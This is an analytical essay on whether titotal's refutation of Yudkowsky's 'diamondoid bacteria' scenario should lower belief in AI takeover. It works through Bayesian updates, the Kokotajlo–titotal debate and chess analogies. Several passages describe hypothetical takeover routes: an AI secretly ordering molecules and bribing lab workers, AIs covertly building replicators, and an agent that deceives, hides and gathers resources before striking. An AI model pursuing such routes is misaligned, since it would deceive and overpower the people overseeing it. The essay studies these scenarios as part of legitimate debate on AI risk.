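# Does refuting one AI takeover scenario weaken the case for AI catastrophe?

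## The diamondoid bacteria scenario and the dispute over its failure

Many people who warn that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity have in mind superintelligence, an AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Part of their case is the capability argument, the general claim that a mind far more capable than ours would find some way to overpower us, whatever that way is. The claim is abstract, so listeners tend to ask how a computer program would do this. Writers answer by describing a route, one particular way an AI might overpower humanity, and some return to the same detailed story for years. A story used like this is a showcase scenario.

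The best-known scenario used to illustrate AI takeover comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about superintelligence for two decades. In his story, the AI invents molecular nanotechnology, a proposed technology in which machines build products, including copies of themselves, by placing atoms or molecules precisely. The AI uses it to make "diamondoid bacteria", which kill every human at the same moment. In 2023 a physicist reviewed the research and concluded that nobody is anywhere near building such things. People who accept that conclusion still disagree about how much it should reduce their fear of AI.

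### The scenario and its history

The usually quoted version comes from *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's June 2022 essay, which gives 43 numbered points on why artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with the full breadth of human abilities) is likely to kill us. MIRI hosts a later edition with the passage almost unchanged.

Yudkowsky begins his second point by arguing that an AI with high enough cognitive powers and a moderately wide channel to the outside world would have little difficulty bootstrapping itself to overwhelming power without human infrastructure. His usual "concrete example" is nanotechnology. The AI gets onto the internet, orders custom biological molecules from commercial suppliers, and bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know who the client is to do a little laboratory work. The result is a crude nanofactory, which builds better machinery, which builds the diamondoid bacteria.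 The bacteria multiply, spread around the world unnoticed and kill everyone at once.

Yudkowsky calls this his "lower-bound model". He means that a superintelligence could do at least this well, and perhaps much better with something that no human has thought of, not that it would do this particular thing. He trusts the lower bound because people have analysed in some detail what nanotechnology could physically attain, and he thinks even the cautious end of that analysis is enough for his point.

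The story serves the essay both as an illustration and as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. Losing the illustration matters little, because another could replace it. The lower bound, however, is a claim about the world, and Yudkowsky set it too high if nobody can build the machines. A superintelligence might still be deadly by some other route, but the analysis of nanotechnology would no longer be a reason to think so.

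Nanotechnology was Yudkowsky's favourite route to AI takeover in 2022, but he already listed others. His third point gives five kinds of AI so dangerous that their makers would have to get everything right the first time. Two could build a "nanosystem", with or without permission. Another could break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself, another could treat humans as manipulable machinery, and the last could improve itself until it could do one of these things.

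The scenario's name was also confusing. In chemistry, diamondoids are a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons, but nanotechnology advocates use the word for any very stiff, diamond-like solid. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2023) wrote that the earliest use of the full phrase they could find was a tweet of 15 September 2021. Titotal took it to be Yudkowsky's own coinage, used with poetic licence, which readers could easily mistake for an established scientific term.

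The story is much older than the phrase. Yudkowsky (2006) told it in a draft chapter for an academic volume on global catastrophic risks, which Oxford published two years later as *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008). In the chapter, a very fast AI solves the protein folding problem, working out what shape a protein will take from its chemical sequence. It uses the result to get an extremely primitive nanosystem, then develops better and better systems until it reaches full molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky estimated that this would take about a week, and acknowledged that the plan was just something he had come up with. He noted that at a millionfold speedup, a week would allow about 19,500 years of thinking, and that with that long to think he might find a better way. He listed a few possibilities, then gave up, writing "I'm not that smart."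 By about 2013 he was telling the story with diamondoid nanotechnology as its last stage, and calling it an illustration he often used.

One early objection has since lost most of its force. Critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without absurd amounts of computing power. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky reminds them of AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program that made accurate predictions of protein shapes routine. This counts in his favour, but it concerns the first step of the story. Critics in 2023 attacked a later step, where the machinery stops being biological.

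### What titotal found

Between the early 2000s and the early 2010s, a small group of scientists called the nanofactory collaboration tried to work out how to build roughly the kind of machine Yudkowsky describes. They followed the ideas of Eric Drexler, the engineer who first championed molecular nanotechnology, and hoped for commercial nanofactories by 2030. titotal found that every publication on their list was theoretical or computational. The calculations looked competent and produced some promising designs for the first step, placing two carbon atoms on a diamond surface, but also revealed serious obstacles to doing it at scale. Only one experimental team joined, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. The team spent ten months on diamond, got a few blurry microscope images, and switched to silicon, which is far easier to handle. The collaboration never placed the carbon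 atoms. Based on this record, titotal guessed that Drexler-style nanofactories are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all. When asked directly about Yudkowsky's scenario, Moriarty said we are a very long way from it.

The qualification "at the current rate of research" matters a great deal, since a superintelligence would presumably change that rate. titotal guessed that even a very advanced AI would get stuck on slow laboratory work, but marked that part as much more speculative than the rest. The post opens with a disclaimer that titotal simulates matter at the nanoscale for a living but doesn't specialise in this particular branch. The investigation's firmest finding is that the people who tried hardest to take the first step towards diamondoid machines didn't manage it.

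Some critics had already gone further than the physicist titotal. Émile Torres, a philosopher hostile to the movement around AI risk, had cited the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" as a reason to dismiss the whole worry. When a reader complained that titotal's post hardly engaged with the danger from superintelligence, titotal denied having offered a conclusive debunking of AI risk as a whole; the post examined one specific method that Yudkowsky had proposed. Yudkowsky kept the scenario but changed its label. In a November 2023 comment on the post, he wrote that he had mostly moved to talking about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the word "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of any known way to assemble diamond lattices.

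### Two positions on what follows

On one view, the failure should weaken the general claim somewhat. Yudkowsky had many years to choose an example, and he chose one that he believed detailed analysis had already established. Then someone with relevant training looked closely and found serious practical difficulties at the first step. That suggests he overestimated what intelligence alone can do in the physical world, and the capability argument depends on the same estimate. It also casts doubt on routes that nobody has examined as carefully. Jessica Wen, a commenter with a background in materials science, asked under titotal's post for similar breakdowns of the other AI doom stories, and expected that this would not be the only one to run into engineering problems.

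The opposing view is that the capability argument never depended on the diamondoid bacteria example. People who expect a superintelligence to win expect it because such a mind would be better than we are at finding ways to win. On this view, one human's bad guess about the method is evidence about that person, but almost none about how many methods exist. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to Wen, called the failure of an amateur's first guess "very little evidence". He argued that a million superintelligences would surely produce many technological marvels, and that Yudkowsky would have failed if asked beforehand how to build any one of them.

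Forum readers continued the argument through an analogy about a ship that is supposed to sink when its boilers explode, and neither side conceded much. But the two views are closer than the tone of the exchanges suggests. Kokotajlo's "very little" still gives the failure some weight, and someone who thinks it should count against the capability argument can still think the argument is probably right. They disagree about how much weight the failure deserves, so it helps to have a way to quantify it.

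### Credence and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability: someone with a credence of 20% in rain thinks that rain has one chance in five. An update is a change of credence in response to evidence. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update, and it is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 20% makes odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. The rule is then a single multiplication:

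odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. With H for the claim and E for the evidence:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

Suppose a cyclist has 20% credence that her tyre has a slow puncture, so her odds are 0.25 (all numbers here are illustrative). She pumps up the tyre and leaves it overnight. A punctured tyre would be soft by morning 90% of the time, and an old but intact one 15% of the time. If she finds the tyre soft, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.15 = 6 and her new odds are 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. Probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so her credence rises to 1.5 / 2.5 = 60%. If she finds the tyre firm, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.85, about 0.12, and her credence drops to about 3%.

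Two features of the rule matter for the dispute over the diamondoid bacteria. First, evidence changes a belief only to the extent that it is more likely if the belief is true than if it is false, or the reverse. If sound tyres went soft as often as punctured ones, the ratio would be 1, and finding a soft tyre would not change the cyclist's estimate that she had a puncture. Second, the average of the estimates she might end up with, weighted by their chances, must equal the estimate she started with. Before she checks, she has a 30% chance of finding the tyre soft and raising her estimate to 60%, and a 70% chance of finding it firm and lowering it to about 3%, which averages to her original 20%. So anyone who would become more confident on seeing one result must become less confident on seeing the opposite result, if only slightly. A reader who would have grown more worried about AI on learning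 that diamondoid bacteria are feasible therefore can't consistently treat the news that they are infeasible as irrelevant.

Kokotajlo's side thinks the capability argument's showcase scenario was likely to be found implausible whether or not the argument is true. People are bad at guessing future technology, so a favourite story would probably fail even in a world where superintelligence is overwhelmingly powerful. If, for illustration, the probability of such a failure is 90% when the argument is true and 95% when it is false, the likelihood ratio is about 0.95, and a person who began 50% confident in the argument ends at about 49%. The critics think that if intelligence really had that much power over matter, a carefully chosen example would have had a decent chance of surviving inspection. If they put the probability of failure at 40% when the argument is true and 80% when it is false,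 the ratio is 0.5 and the same person falls to 33%. Someone who began at 90% would fall to 82% on the critics' ratio and would hardly move on Kokotajlo's.

These figures are for the capability argument alone, and a catastrophe requires more than capability. In its edition of *AGI Ruin*, MIRI traces the danger to three ideas: that an intelligent system can have almost any goal, that engineers don't know how to give a very capable one the right goals, and that an AI with nearly any goal would gain by acquiring resources and removing obstacles, including humans. None of these is about nanotechnology. Suppose a person thinks there is a 40% chance of catastrophe if the capability argument is true, and no chance of this kind of catastrophe if it is false. If their credence in the capability argument falls from 50% to 33%, as it does on the critics' figures, their credence in catastrophe falls from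 20% to about 13%. On Kokotajlo's ratio, it stays above 19%.

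## How much the refutation actually refuted

Yudkowsky's scenario combines several claims, and evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched. It helps to separate four:

1. The diamond claim: machines made of diamond-like carbon could build copies of themselves.
2. The replicator claim: some self-copying machine, in whatever material, could greatly outperform living things.
3. The speed claim: a superintelligence could develop such a machine within a few years.
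4. The secrecy claim: it could do this without anyone noticing in time to stop it.

The diamond claim is the narrowest. If it is false, the replicator claim can still be true, because replicators might be built from one of many other materials. If the replicator claim is false, so is the speed claim, and if either of those is false, so is the secrecy claim.

Yudkowsky's lower bound is mostly about speed and secrecy, but the nanotechnology analysis behind it is relevant to the diamond and replicator claims. Calculating how strong a finished machine would be doesn't show how many years of laboratory work it would take to make the first one. Yudkowsky relies on the AI's intelligence to shorten that work, and most of the argument in the comments on titotal's post was about whether he can.

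### Diamond

The research titotal reviewed bears most directly on the diamond claim. Part of it is chemistry simulated on computers. A tool a few atoms wide can't grip anything, so it has to bond to its cargo and then break the bond at the right moment. titotal compares this to a bricklayer who must glue a hand to each brick, glue the brick to the wall, and then rip the hand away. In one paper's simulations, a tool with germanium atoms at its tip carried a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface. The pair bonded to the surface easily, but when the tool pulled back, it took less energy to tear the pair off than to leave it there. The tool failed to deposit its cargo four times out of five, and a version with silicon at the tip failed every time. A later paper reported that the germanium tool worked every time in a more advanced simulation. titotal found this hard to believe but didn't feel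 able to rule it out. The first paper also reported that two tools would fuse if their cargoes touched, and that a tool could spoil its own cargo by pulling hydrogen atoms off a neighbour.

The rest of the refutation draws on the laboratory record. Moriarty told titotal that much of the trouble with diamond came from the microscope's tip. A researcher working on silicon can restore a damaged tip by pushing it into the surface, but one working on diamond has to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and move it back, which is slow.

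These two kinds of evidence shouldn't count equally against a superintelligence. One underfunded team's ten months of work can show little more than that a task is hard for people with 2008 microscopes. But tools sticking to each other is a chemical problem that a superintelligence would also face, though it might find a way to keep them apart or a better design.

Kokotajlo and titotal read this record very differently. In the comments under titotal's post, Kokotajlo gave about 80% credence that a self-copying, general-purpose nanofactory made of diamondoid is possible in principle. titotal put it between 0 and 10%, because a single unworkable step would ruin the whole process and the research had already turned up several steps that might not work. When every step must work, the probability of success can fall quickly. If a process has ten steps and each has an independent 80% chance of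 being workable (illustrative numbers), the chance that all ten work is about 11%. Kokotajlo was asking whether any arrangement of atoms would do the job. There are far more designs than anyone has tried, so the failure of one tool is weak evidence against that possibility. Nobody has the evidence to settle the disagreement, and both estimates are guesses.

### Other materials

Kokotajlo and titotal nearly agree once the machine can be made of anything. Kokotajlo's credence rose to 95%, with the remaining 5% covering the chance that his whole picture was wrong, and titotal's went above 95%.

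Kokotajlo and titotal meant different things, though. Kokotajlo meant a machine dramatically more impressive and more programmable than ordinary life. titotal meant something self-replicating and "more impressive than bacteria and viruses", and added that they had no idea how impressive the limits of possibility are. A somewhat hardier microbe would meet titotal's standard but not Kokotajlo's, and it wouldn't necessarily threaten anyone. So titotal's 95% doesn't extend to a machine that could kill everybody. It does mean that titotal, the best-known critic of the diamondoid scenario, never claimed to have refuted the replicator claim. Living cells already copy themselves, and the area of nanotechnology that titotal found most promising builds with DNA. Researchers have folded DNA into cubes and flasks, and one team used a DNA device to target tumours in mice.

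Kokotajlo also guessed at what will actually happen. He gave about 50% to the appearance of "some sort of super powerful nanofactory-like thing" and about 5% to its being made of diamondoid. These numbers show how little he had riding on the material. Suppose the 5% is part of the 50%, so that 45% goes to other materials, and suppose someone then proves that diamondoid machines will never exist. He has to drop the 5% and rescale what is left:

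P(nanofactory | not diamondoid) = 0.45 / 0.95 ≈ 47%

Completely refuting the diamond claim would lower his estimate from 50% to about 47%, or to about 49% if he meant 5% of the 50%. Both figures assume that diamond's failure is no evidence against other materials, which is generous. If diamond fails because atoms are hard to place precisely in general, his credence in the other materials should fall somewhat too.

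A commenter called Muireall pointed out that the supposed advantage of diamondoid machines is their stiffness, which is meant to let them place atoms exactly and get the same result every time. Without stiff parts, a design becomes more like biology, where molecules wander into position, any step may fail, and the system needs a lot of machinery for repair and recycling. Giving up diamond makes it more likely that some machine is possible, but weakens the argument that the machine would be far better than a bacterium.

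### From "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded"

When Yudkowsky switched to "covalently bonded" bacteria, he moved from the first claim towards the second. In a covalent bond, the most common bond in organic chemistry, atoms share electrons. titotal objected that the new term was worse than the old one, because every existing bacterium is full of covalent bonds. Taken literally, the new term doesn't describe any new kind of machine.

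Yudkowsky's intended claim is easier to defend. A protein is a long chain with covalent bonds along its length, but its folded shape depends largely on much weaker attractions. Breaking a covalent bond typically takes hundreds of kilojoules per mole, while breaking a hydrogen bond, one of these weaker attractions, takes about ten. Diamond, by contrast, has strong bonds in every direction. In a later exchange, Yudkowsky explained that he meant molecular machinery much stronger than biology's, which natural selection can't reach by small mutations but a designer could. titotal accepted that somebody could say this without misstating any chemistry, and suggested wording for it, but still doubted that the machines would work in practice.

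Whether the change is a clarification or a retreat depends partly on what "diamondoid" meant before. Yudkowsky explained it as tightly covalently bonded carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Nanotechnology advocates used the word more loosely, even for sapphire and silicon carbide. By that usage, he was restating an old claim with a new word. But most readers took him to mean something like diamond, and to them he gave up the specific claim and kept a vaguer one that is harder to check.

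The old word caused panic, which was a reason to change it, but the new word doesn't provide the missing method of assembly. The new term also still describes strong bonds, which kept the tool in the simulations from releasing its cargo. Enzymes avoid this problem by holding molecules weakly enough to release them. So the change clears up a confusion about materials but doesn't affect the claim about speed.

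Yudkowsky could reply that people can sometimes see that a machine is possible long before they know how to build it. He and Nate Soares make a similar argument in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that scientists have predicted many inventions decades or centuries before engineers could build them, in cases where the scientists could already reason about the technology. That is a fair defence of believing the machine is possible. But if the delay has sometimes lasted centuries, the same history is a problem for any argument that needs the machine to be built within a few years.

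### Why human difficulty might not matter

Kokotajlo mainly objected that titotal's post answered the wrong question. He agreed that ordinary human science probably won't develop this technology in our lifetimes, but he wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could develop it in a few years or less. He chose that deadline because an AI that needed ten years would probably have found a better way to take over by then.

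He divided research into ideas, experiments and computing power. Good ideas would be cheap for a million superintelligences, so the limit would be either experimental data or the computing power to run simulations. Nobody knows how much of these the problem needs, so he proposed spreading credence over many orders of magnitude, meaning successive tenfold increases over what humans have already done. As an example of the method, he suggested giving 5% to the first tenfold increase being enough, then 5% of what remained to the next, and so on. If q is the share given to each step and n is the number of tenfold increases the AIs can manage, the chance of success is:

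P(success) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

With q at 5%, ten thousand times the human effort (n = 4) gives about 19%. Reaching Kokotajlo's 50% would take between 13 and 14 tenfold increases, which is more research than anyone could do on Earth in a few years. With q at 16%, four tenfold increases are enough to reach 50%. The 5% was only an example, so this doesn't show that he contradicted himself, but the result depends heavily on two quantities that nobody has measured. Kokotajlo openly said that he had made up his 50%, and that as far as he could tell titotal was doing the same.

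He also thought that titotal relied too much on recent rates of progress. World output doubled roughly every 600 years in 1600 and doubles roughly every 20 years now, about thirty times as fast. On that scale, saying in 1600 that flying machines were at least a hundred years away is like saying today that something is at least three years away. This is a good reason to distrust titotal's 60 years as a forecast for a world full of advanced AI, though titotal never meant it as one. But world output is a crude measure of progress in one difficult area of chemistry.

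titotal replied with a dilemma. If the AI relies on people in a laboratory, the work goes at the pace of people, who have to order parts, wait for deliveries, prepare samples, maintain equipment and find out what went wrong with the last experiment. If the AI wants to do without them, someone has to build a specialised automated laboratory first. That also needs people, would probably take more than a few years, and can't make use of the nanotechnology that it is meant to produce. Kokotajlo answered that people in the laboratory would only be the AI's hands, so they needn't set the pace. With an obedient nation at its disposal, he thought, a million superintelligences might build the automated laboratory in less than a year, or a couple of years at most.

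A simple formula shows where they disagree. Let T be the time the project would take at today's pace and L the share of that time spent on physical work. If the AI speeds up physical work by a factor a and thinking by a factor b, the new time is:

new time = T × [L / a + (1 − L) / b]

Suppose T is 60 years and half of it is physical work. Even with instantaneous thinking, the project would still take 30 years, and the AI would have to do the physical work ten times faster to finish in three. If only 5% of the time is physical work, instantaneous thinking alone brings the total down to three years. Kokotajlo expects a superintelligence to need fewer experiments and to run many at once, while titotal expects it to need a great many and to wait for most of them. The failed attempts on diamond slightly favour titotal, because they ran into an obstacle that theorists hadn't predicted and experimenters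 found only by trying. But those theorists were human, and Kokotajlo can fairly reply that whether a superintelligence would predict such obstacles better is the point in dispute.

### A billion years without a laboratory

Another commenter on the post imagined 10,000 of the smartest human scientists and engineers, immortal and with perfect memories, thinking about the problem for a billion years. They would have 10^30 computer operations in total for simulations, and could run only the experiments that an AI in a hurry could run, which means effectively no interesting ones. The commenter guessed that this team had perhaps a 40% chance of designing the technology, then asked readers to suppose that a superintelligence is like the team but more capable.

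The person they were arguing with, who runs a company trying to develop molecular nanotechnology, answered "absolutely not". They compared the task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back, where even a billion years of thought doesn't help if you can't look. They also objected that 10^30 operations would keep the largest supercomputer busy for about 30,000 years, which is far more computation than an AI in hiding could use. The first commenter conceded that this number was a very rough guess and perhaps too high.

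The comparison with fingers is too strong. The scientists know nothing that constrains the number of fingers, whereas the equations that govern atoms are well known. But solving those equations accurately takes an enormous amount of computation. According to the company's founder, simulating these reactions properly needs methods whose computation grows with the seventh power of the number of electrons, so a system twice as large takes 128 times as much. Less demanding methods make approximations, and researchers learn which approximations to trust by comparing the results with experiments.

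A third commenter objected that the same reasoning would have ruled out AlphaFold. The founder's answer is the best point on the sceptical side. AlphaFold learned from hundreds of thousands of protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring, and there is no such collection for diamondoid machine parts. An AI could train itself on simulations instead, but it wouldn't know which simulations were wrong. Published chemistry doesn't fully solve the problem either, because many results don't replicate and it is hard to tell which from the papers alone.

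The third commenter still thought that a superintelligence might notice patterns in existing data that no human has seen, prove useful simplifications, or find a restricted kind of design for which the cheap methods are reliable. Nobody in the thread could rule this out. The founder, who expects the technology to work, believed that an AI could eventually develop good shortcuts for simulating these machines, but not in a single attempt with no new experiments. That is a much weaker claim than saying that intelligence can't help, and it is consistent with a superintelligence succeeding after several rounds of well-chosen experiments. The number of rounds matters because each one takes time and gives people another chance to notice.

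### Doing it unnoticed

The evidence most weakens the idea that the AI could work in secret. In Yudkowsky's story, the AI needs so little laboratory work that one person can do it without knowing who the client is. If it needs hundreds of rounds of experiments, it also needs staff, equipment and suppliers, and probably a building full of unusual machines. The company's founder said that no existing laboratory was equipped for the relevant research, that preparing one would take years, and that nobody could plausibly do it in secret. titotal thought that people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping such a project if they looked.

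Kokotajlo didn't really contest this. He said he had never assumed secrecy, and that working covertly would probably make the task significantly harder because the AIs would get far less research done. The obedient nation that makes his timetable plausible would be hard to hide. titotal asked whether anyone in it would tip off the outside world, and added that an AI able to control people's minds would hardly need nanotechnology. Kokotajlo set that question aside to focus on the main argument.

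Later in the discussion, Kokotajlo said that AIs needn't invent nanotechnology before taking over, and that they were less likely to invent it by then than at some later point while still on Earth. titotal replied that nanotechnology invented after humanity's defeat has no bearing on whether an AI could use it to defeat humanity. Kokotajlo's 50% was his estimate of the chance that a powerful nanofactory of some sort appears, including in worlds where the AIs have already won by other means. His credence in Yudkowsky's story, with its hidden preparation and sudden strike, must be lower, but he never gave a number for it.

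One commenter said that easy nanotechnology is essential to a particular version of AI catastrophe, in which everyone dies with no warning and the AI never has to depend on human supply chains. The commenter added that human civilisation could still be vulnerable in other ways. None of the four claims has to be true for an AI to seize power slowly and in plain view, using technology that already exists.

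## Predicting the winner without predicting the method

Defenders of the capability argument often say that it has never depended on diamondoid bacteria or any other specific route to takeover, because people can sometimes tell who will win a contest without knowing how they will win. Yudkowsky has long used chess to make this point. If the comparison holds, the argument would hardly be weaker even if titotal were right about every detail of the chemistry.

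### Kasparov, Deep Blue and RandomBlue

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines the chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a weaker opponent. Yudkowsky can't predict Kasparov's moves, because anyone who could do that would play as well as Kasparov. He still expects Kasparov to win, because he knows Kasparov is aiming for checkmate and believes Kasparov is good enough to get it. So he puts most of his probability on the enormous set of final positions in which Kasparov has won. This prediction is vague, but Yudkowsky points out that another enormous set of positions would prove it wrong.

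Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, develops the idea in *Vingean uncertainty*. The article is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a mind greater than ours. His editor, John Campbell, rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The article's main example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers couldn't intuit its moves, but they knew it would try to win. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that we become surer of the game's outcome even as we become less sure of the program's next move.

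Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you can't tell which it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5%. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random, using your probabilities. You would make the same prediction about either player's next move, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. People can't trace every possible game to its end, as someone with unlimited computing power could, so they have to predict the result from what they know about how the player chooses its moves.

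Surprises also mean opposite things in the two games. Deep Blue plays a move x only if it estimates that x has a better chance of winning than every other legal move y. With EU, short for expected utility, standing for the estimated chance of winning:

EU(x) > EU(y) for every y other than x

If Deep Blue makes a move that you thought was poor, you have probably missed something, and you should expect the game to go worse for you. But if the same move comes from RandomBlue, which chooses its moves at random, it is probably just a bad move.

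This gives defenders of the capability argument a good answer to titotal. If diamondoid machines are a dead end, a superintelligence would presumably find that out and do something else, just as a strong player doesn't make the bad moves that spectators suggest. Yudkowsky's guess was poor, which is roughly what you should expect when anyone guesses at the moves of a better player.

### Easy calls and hard calls

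Yudkowsky and Soares use the same distinction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In a passage quoted in one *Book review*, they write that it is very difficult to predict when things will happen, who will do them, and in what order. They call some questions about the future "impossibly hard calls", but think others are fairly easy, such as predictions based on what the laws of physics seem to allow. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their easy call is that if people build superhuman AI, we lose control of it by default.

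One of the book's three parts is a story about an AI called Sable. *Why did you pick this setup?*, part of the book's online supplement, explains that the story was chosen because it was plausible and easy to write. It says that every detail is a chance to be wrong, and that the order of technical breakthroughs is as hard to foresee as the weather a month from now. It also suggests other ways the story could have started. A breakthrough in long-term memory might produce much more general AIs, or progress might stall for a decade until somebody finds a better algorithm. AI might also spread gradually through the economy without any breakthrough, with people patching each problem, until one ordinary day coordinated AIs were able to push humanity aside.

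They also made the story slower than they had to. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says that Galvanic, the fictional company that owns Sable, could have told it to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have skipped a chapter. They say their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. According to *Resources for Chapter 6*, that part's chapter on capability, "We'd Lose", covers how an AI stuck inside a computer could threaten anyone and whether it would need a long time to develop a decisive technology.

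Yudkowsky and Soares use Sable's plan more carefully than Yudkowsky used the diamondoid bacteria in 2022. He presented the bacteria as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. They don't present Sable's plan that way, so a hole in it wouldn't undermine any claim they make for it. Nanotechnology also looked like an easy call in the book's sense, since physics seemed to allow it, but that left open when anyone could build the machines.

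The supplement does give stories some weight. It defines an easy call as one where almost all pathways have the same endpoint, and says that ten stories, or a hundred, might be even more convincing than one. But if a hundred stories that hold up would strengthen the case, then by Bayes' rule a story that fails must weaken it a little. The supplement also challenges unpersuaded readers to write a detailed story in which everything goes well, and predicts that the story will rely on an AI that is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. The challenge is reasonable, but the dispute is about how powerful an AI would realistically be.

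The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, try to argue for the danger without describing an attack at all. Their first premise is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and their second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. They leave open whether this would happen through military weapons, an engineered virus, gradual economic disempowerment or some other means. Instead of asking how AI would destroy us, they ask how we would survive, and find four main ways:

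- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
- Humanity bans the research.
- Powerful AIs have goals that don't lead them to destroy us.
- People reliably detect and disable the AIs that do have such goals.

Cappelen and colleagues think this shifts the burden of proof, because a critic who finds fault with stories of destruction now has to defend a story of survival, and those are speculative too. But by "extremely powerful" they mean having the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, so the first premise still depends on how much intelligence can do in the physical world. Anyone who comes to think it can do less should give more weight to the first way of surviving.

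A second argument is harder to rebut with objections from chemistry. Millions of AIs of roughly human ability, in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons systems, might be enough to defeat us without any of them being brilliant or inventing anything that people couldn't. If this is right, humanity could still be in danger even if the capability argument fails.

### How far chess resembles the real contest

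We know that Kasparov is strong because he beat many people. We know that chess programs are strong for the same reason, and their record took decades to build. According to *Chess and Informatics*, the chess master David Levy bet the computer scientists John McCarthy and Allen Newell $1,000 in 1968 that no computer would defeat him by 1978. He won the bet by beating the program Chess 4.7 by 4.5 to 1.5, but the program won one game, the first that any computer had won against a master. Programs began to beat grandmasters in 1988. Kasparov won his 1996 match against Deep Blue 4–2, as Arbital's *Deep Blue* records, and lost the rematch a year later by one point.

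McCarthy and Newell predicted that computers would win at chess without knowing how. They were right in the long run but lost the bet because they got the date wrong. Anyone who backed Deep Blue in 1996 made a similar mistake. It is much easier to predict that machines will win eventually than to predict whether they will win a particular contest, and takeover scenarios usually require the AI to win within a few years.

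With a long enough record, people can safely predict the results of some games that nobody has played. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess in less than a day without studying any human games, then decisively beat the best existing program. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* describes an imaginary match in which all the world's grandmasters work together against AlphaZero and take a day over each move. The writer would bet their life savings on AlphaZero, which seems sensible because the match is so similar to real ones. The writer also concludes from chess that superintelligence isn't omnipotence.

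We have no record of contests comparable to one between a superintelligence and humanity. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky wrote that if he had seen the outcome of a hundred planets in roughly our situation, he would be talking about that instead. Without such a record, he tried to picture several ways the future could go and asked whether each possibility was allowed or prohibited. He thought that only a few propositions should seem forced, and he treats the claim that a superintelligence would beat us as close to forced.

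Chess also starts both sides with the same pieces, so the better player usually wins, whereas humanity would start with an enormous material advantage over a new AI. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* describes an experiment in which a human played Stockfish 14, an engine far stronger than Deep Blue, with the engine's queen removed. The human won the first three games without much trouble and lost only one of ten, so the engine's much greater skill didn't make up for the missing queen.

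Readers objected that the engine hardly ever meets such positions in normal play, so it may have been choosing worse moves than usual. A more interesting objection was that a clever agent with few resources would avoid an open fight and instead make alliances, deceive people, hide and gather resources until it could win. Chess has no equivalent, because a player who is a queen down can't leave the game and return with more pieces.

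I think this objection is right, and that it weakens the chess analogy in another way. An AI that can leave the board is playing a game with unknown rules, and people can also make moves that chess forbids, such as cutting off its electricity. This openness probably helps the more intelligent side, but the real world lacks the fixed rules and long records that made the chess prediction so safe.

Arbital's article mentions an exception. If a situation is simple and closed enough, we may already know the best way to play, and then no one can play better. A superintelligence playing noughts and crosses against a careful child would get a draw. The physical world as a whole is not that simple or closed, but parts of it may be. For example, if nothing can make a cell culture grow in less than a week, a superintelligence would have to wait a week too.

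Let D be the claim that a struggle between AI and humanity is the kind of contest that greater intelligence decides. Then:

P(AI wins) = P(AI wins | D) × P(D) + P(AI wins | not-D) × P(not-D)

The comparison with Kasparov supports a high value for P(AI wins | D) but provides little evidence about P(D). Suppose, for illustration, that the AI has a 95% chance of winning if D is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Someone who is 70% confident in D should give the AI a 69.5% chance of winning. If the trouble with diamond lowers their confidence in D to 60%, the AI's chance falls to 61%. They can make this adjustment and still agree with everything Yudkowsky wrote about Kasparov.

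A commenter under titotal's post compared a failed example to a failed demonstration in chess. Someone claims that a sequence of ten moves wins from a certain position, tries to prove it by playing from that position, and loses. The commenter asked whether the loss should change your mind at all.

Whether refuting a predicted line of play should weaken your belief that a player will win depends on why you believed it. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes an engine that recommended a line, only for its own move-by-move analysis to show that the line led to a draw, because it had extra pieces but no way to use them. This shouldn't make you doubt that the engine can beat people, since you believe that because of all the games in which it has. But if you have never seen the player play, and the person who told you how strong they were also gave you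 a ten-move line as proof, then refuting that line removes a good part of your reason for believing the claim.

Superintelligence is somewhere between these cases. There is general evidence that intelligence confers power, such as what humans have done to other animals, and this evidence doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's scenario. But nobody has observed a superintelligence in action.

### The charge that nothing could count against it

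If no failed example should reduce confidence in the capability argument, critics can reasonably ask what evidence should. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no evidence could refute. The three critics wrote for Mechanize, an AI company, and begin by saying that people tell them their work will destroy the world, so they have an obvious interest in the answer.

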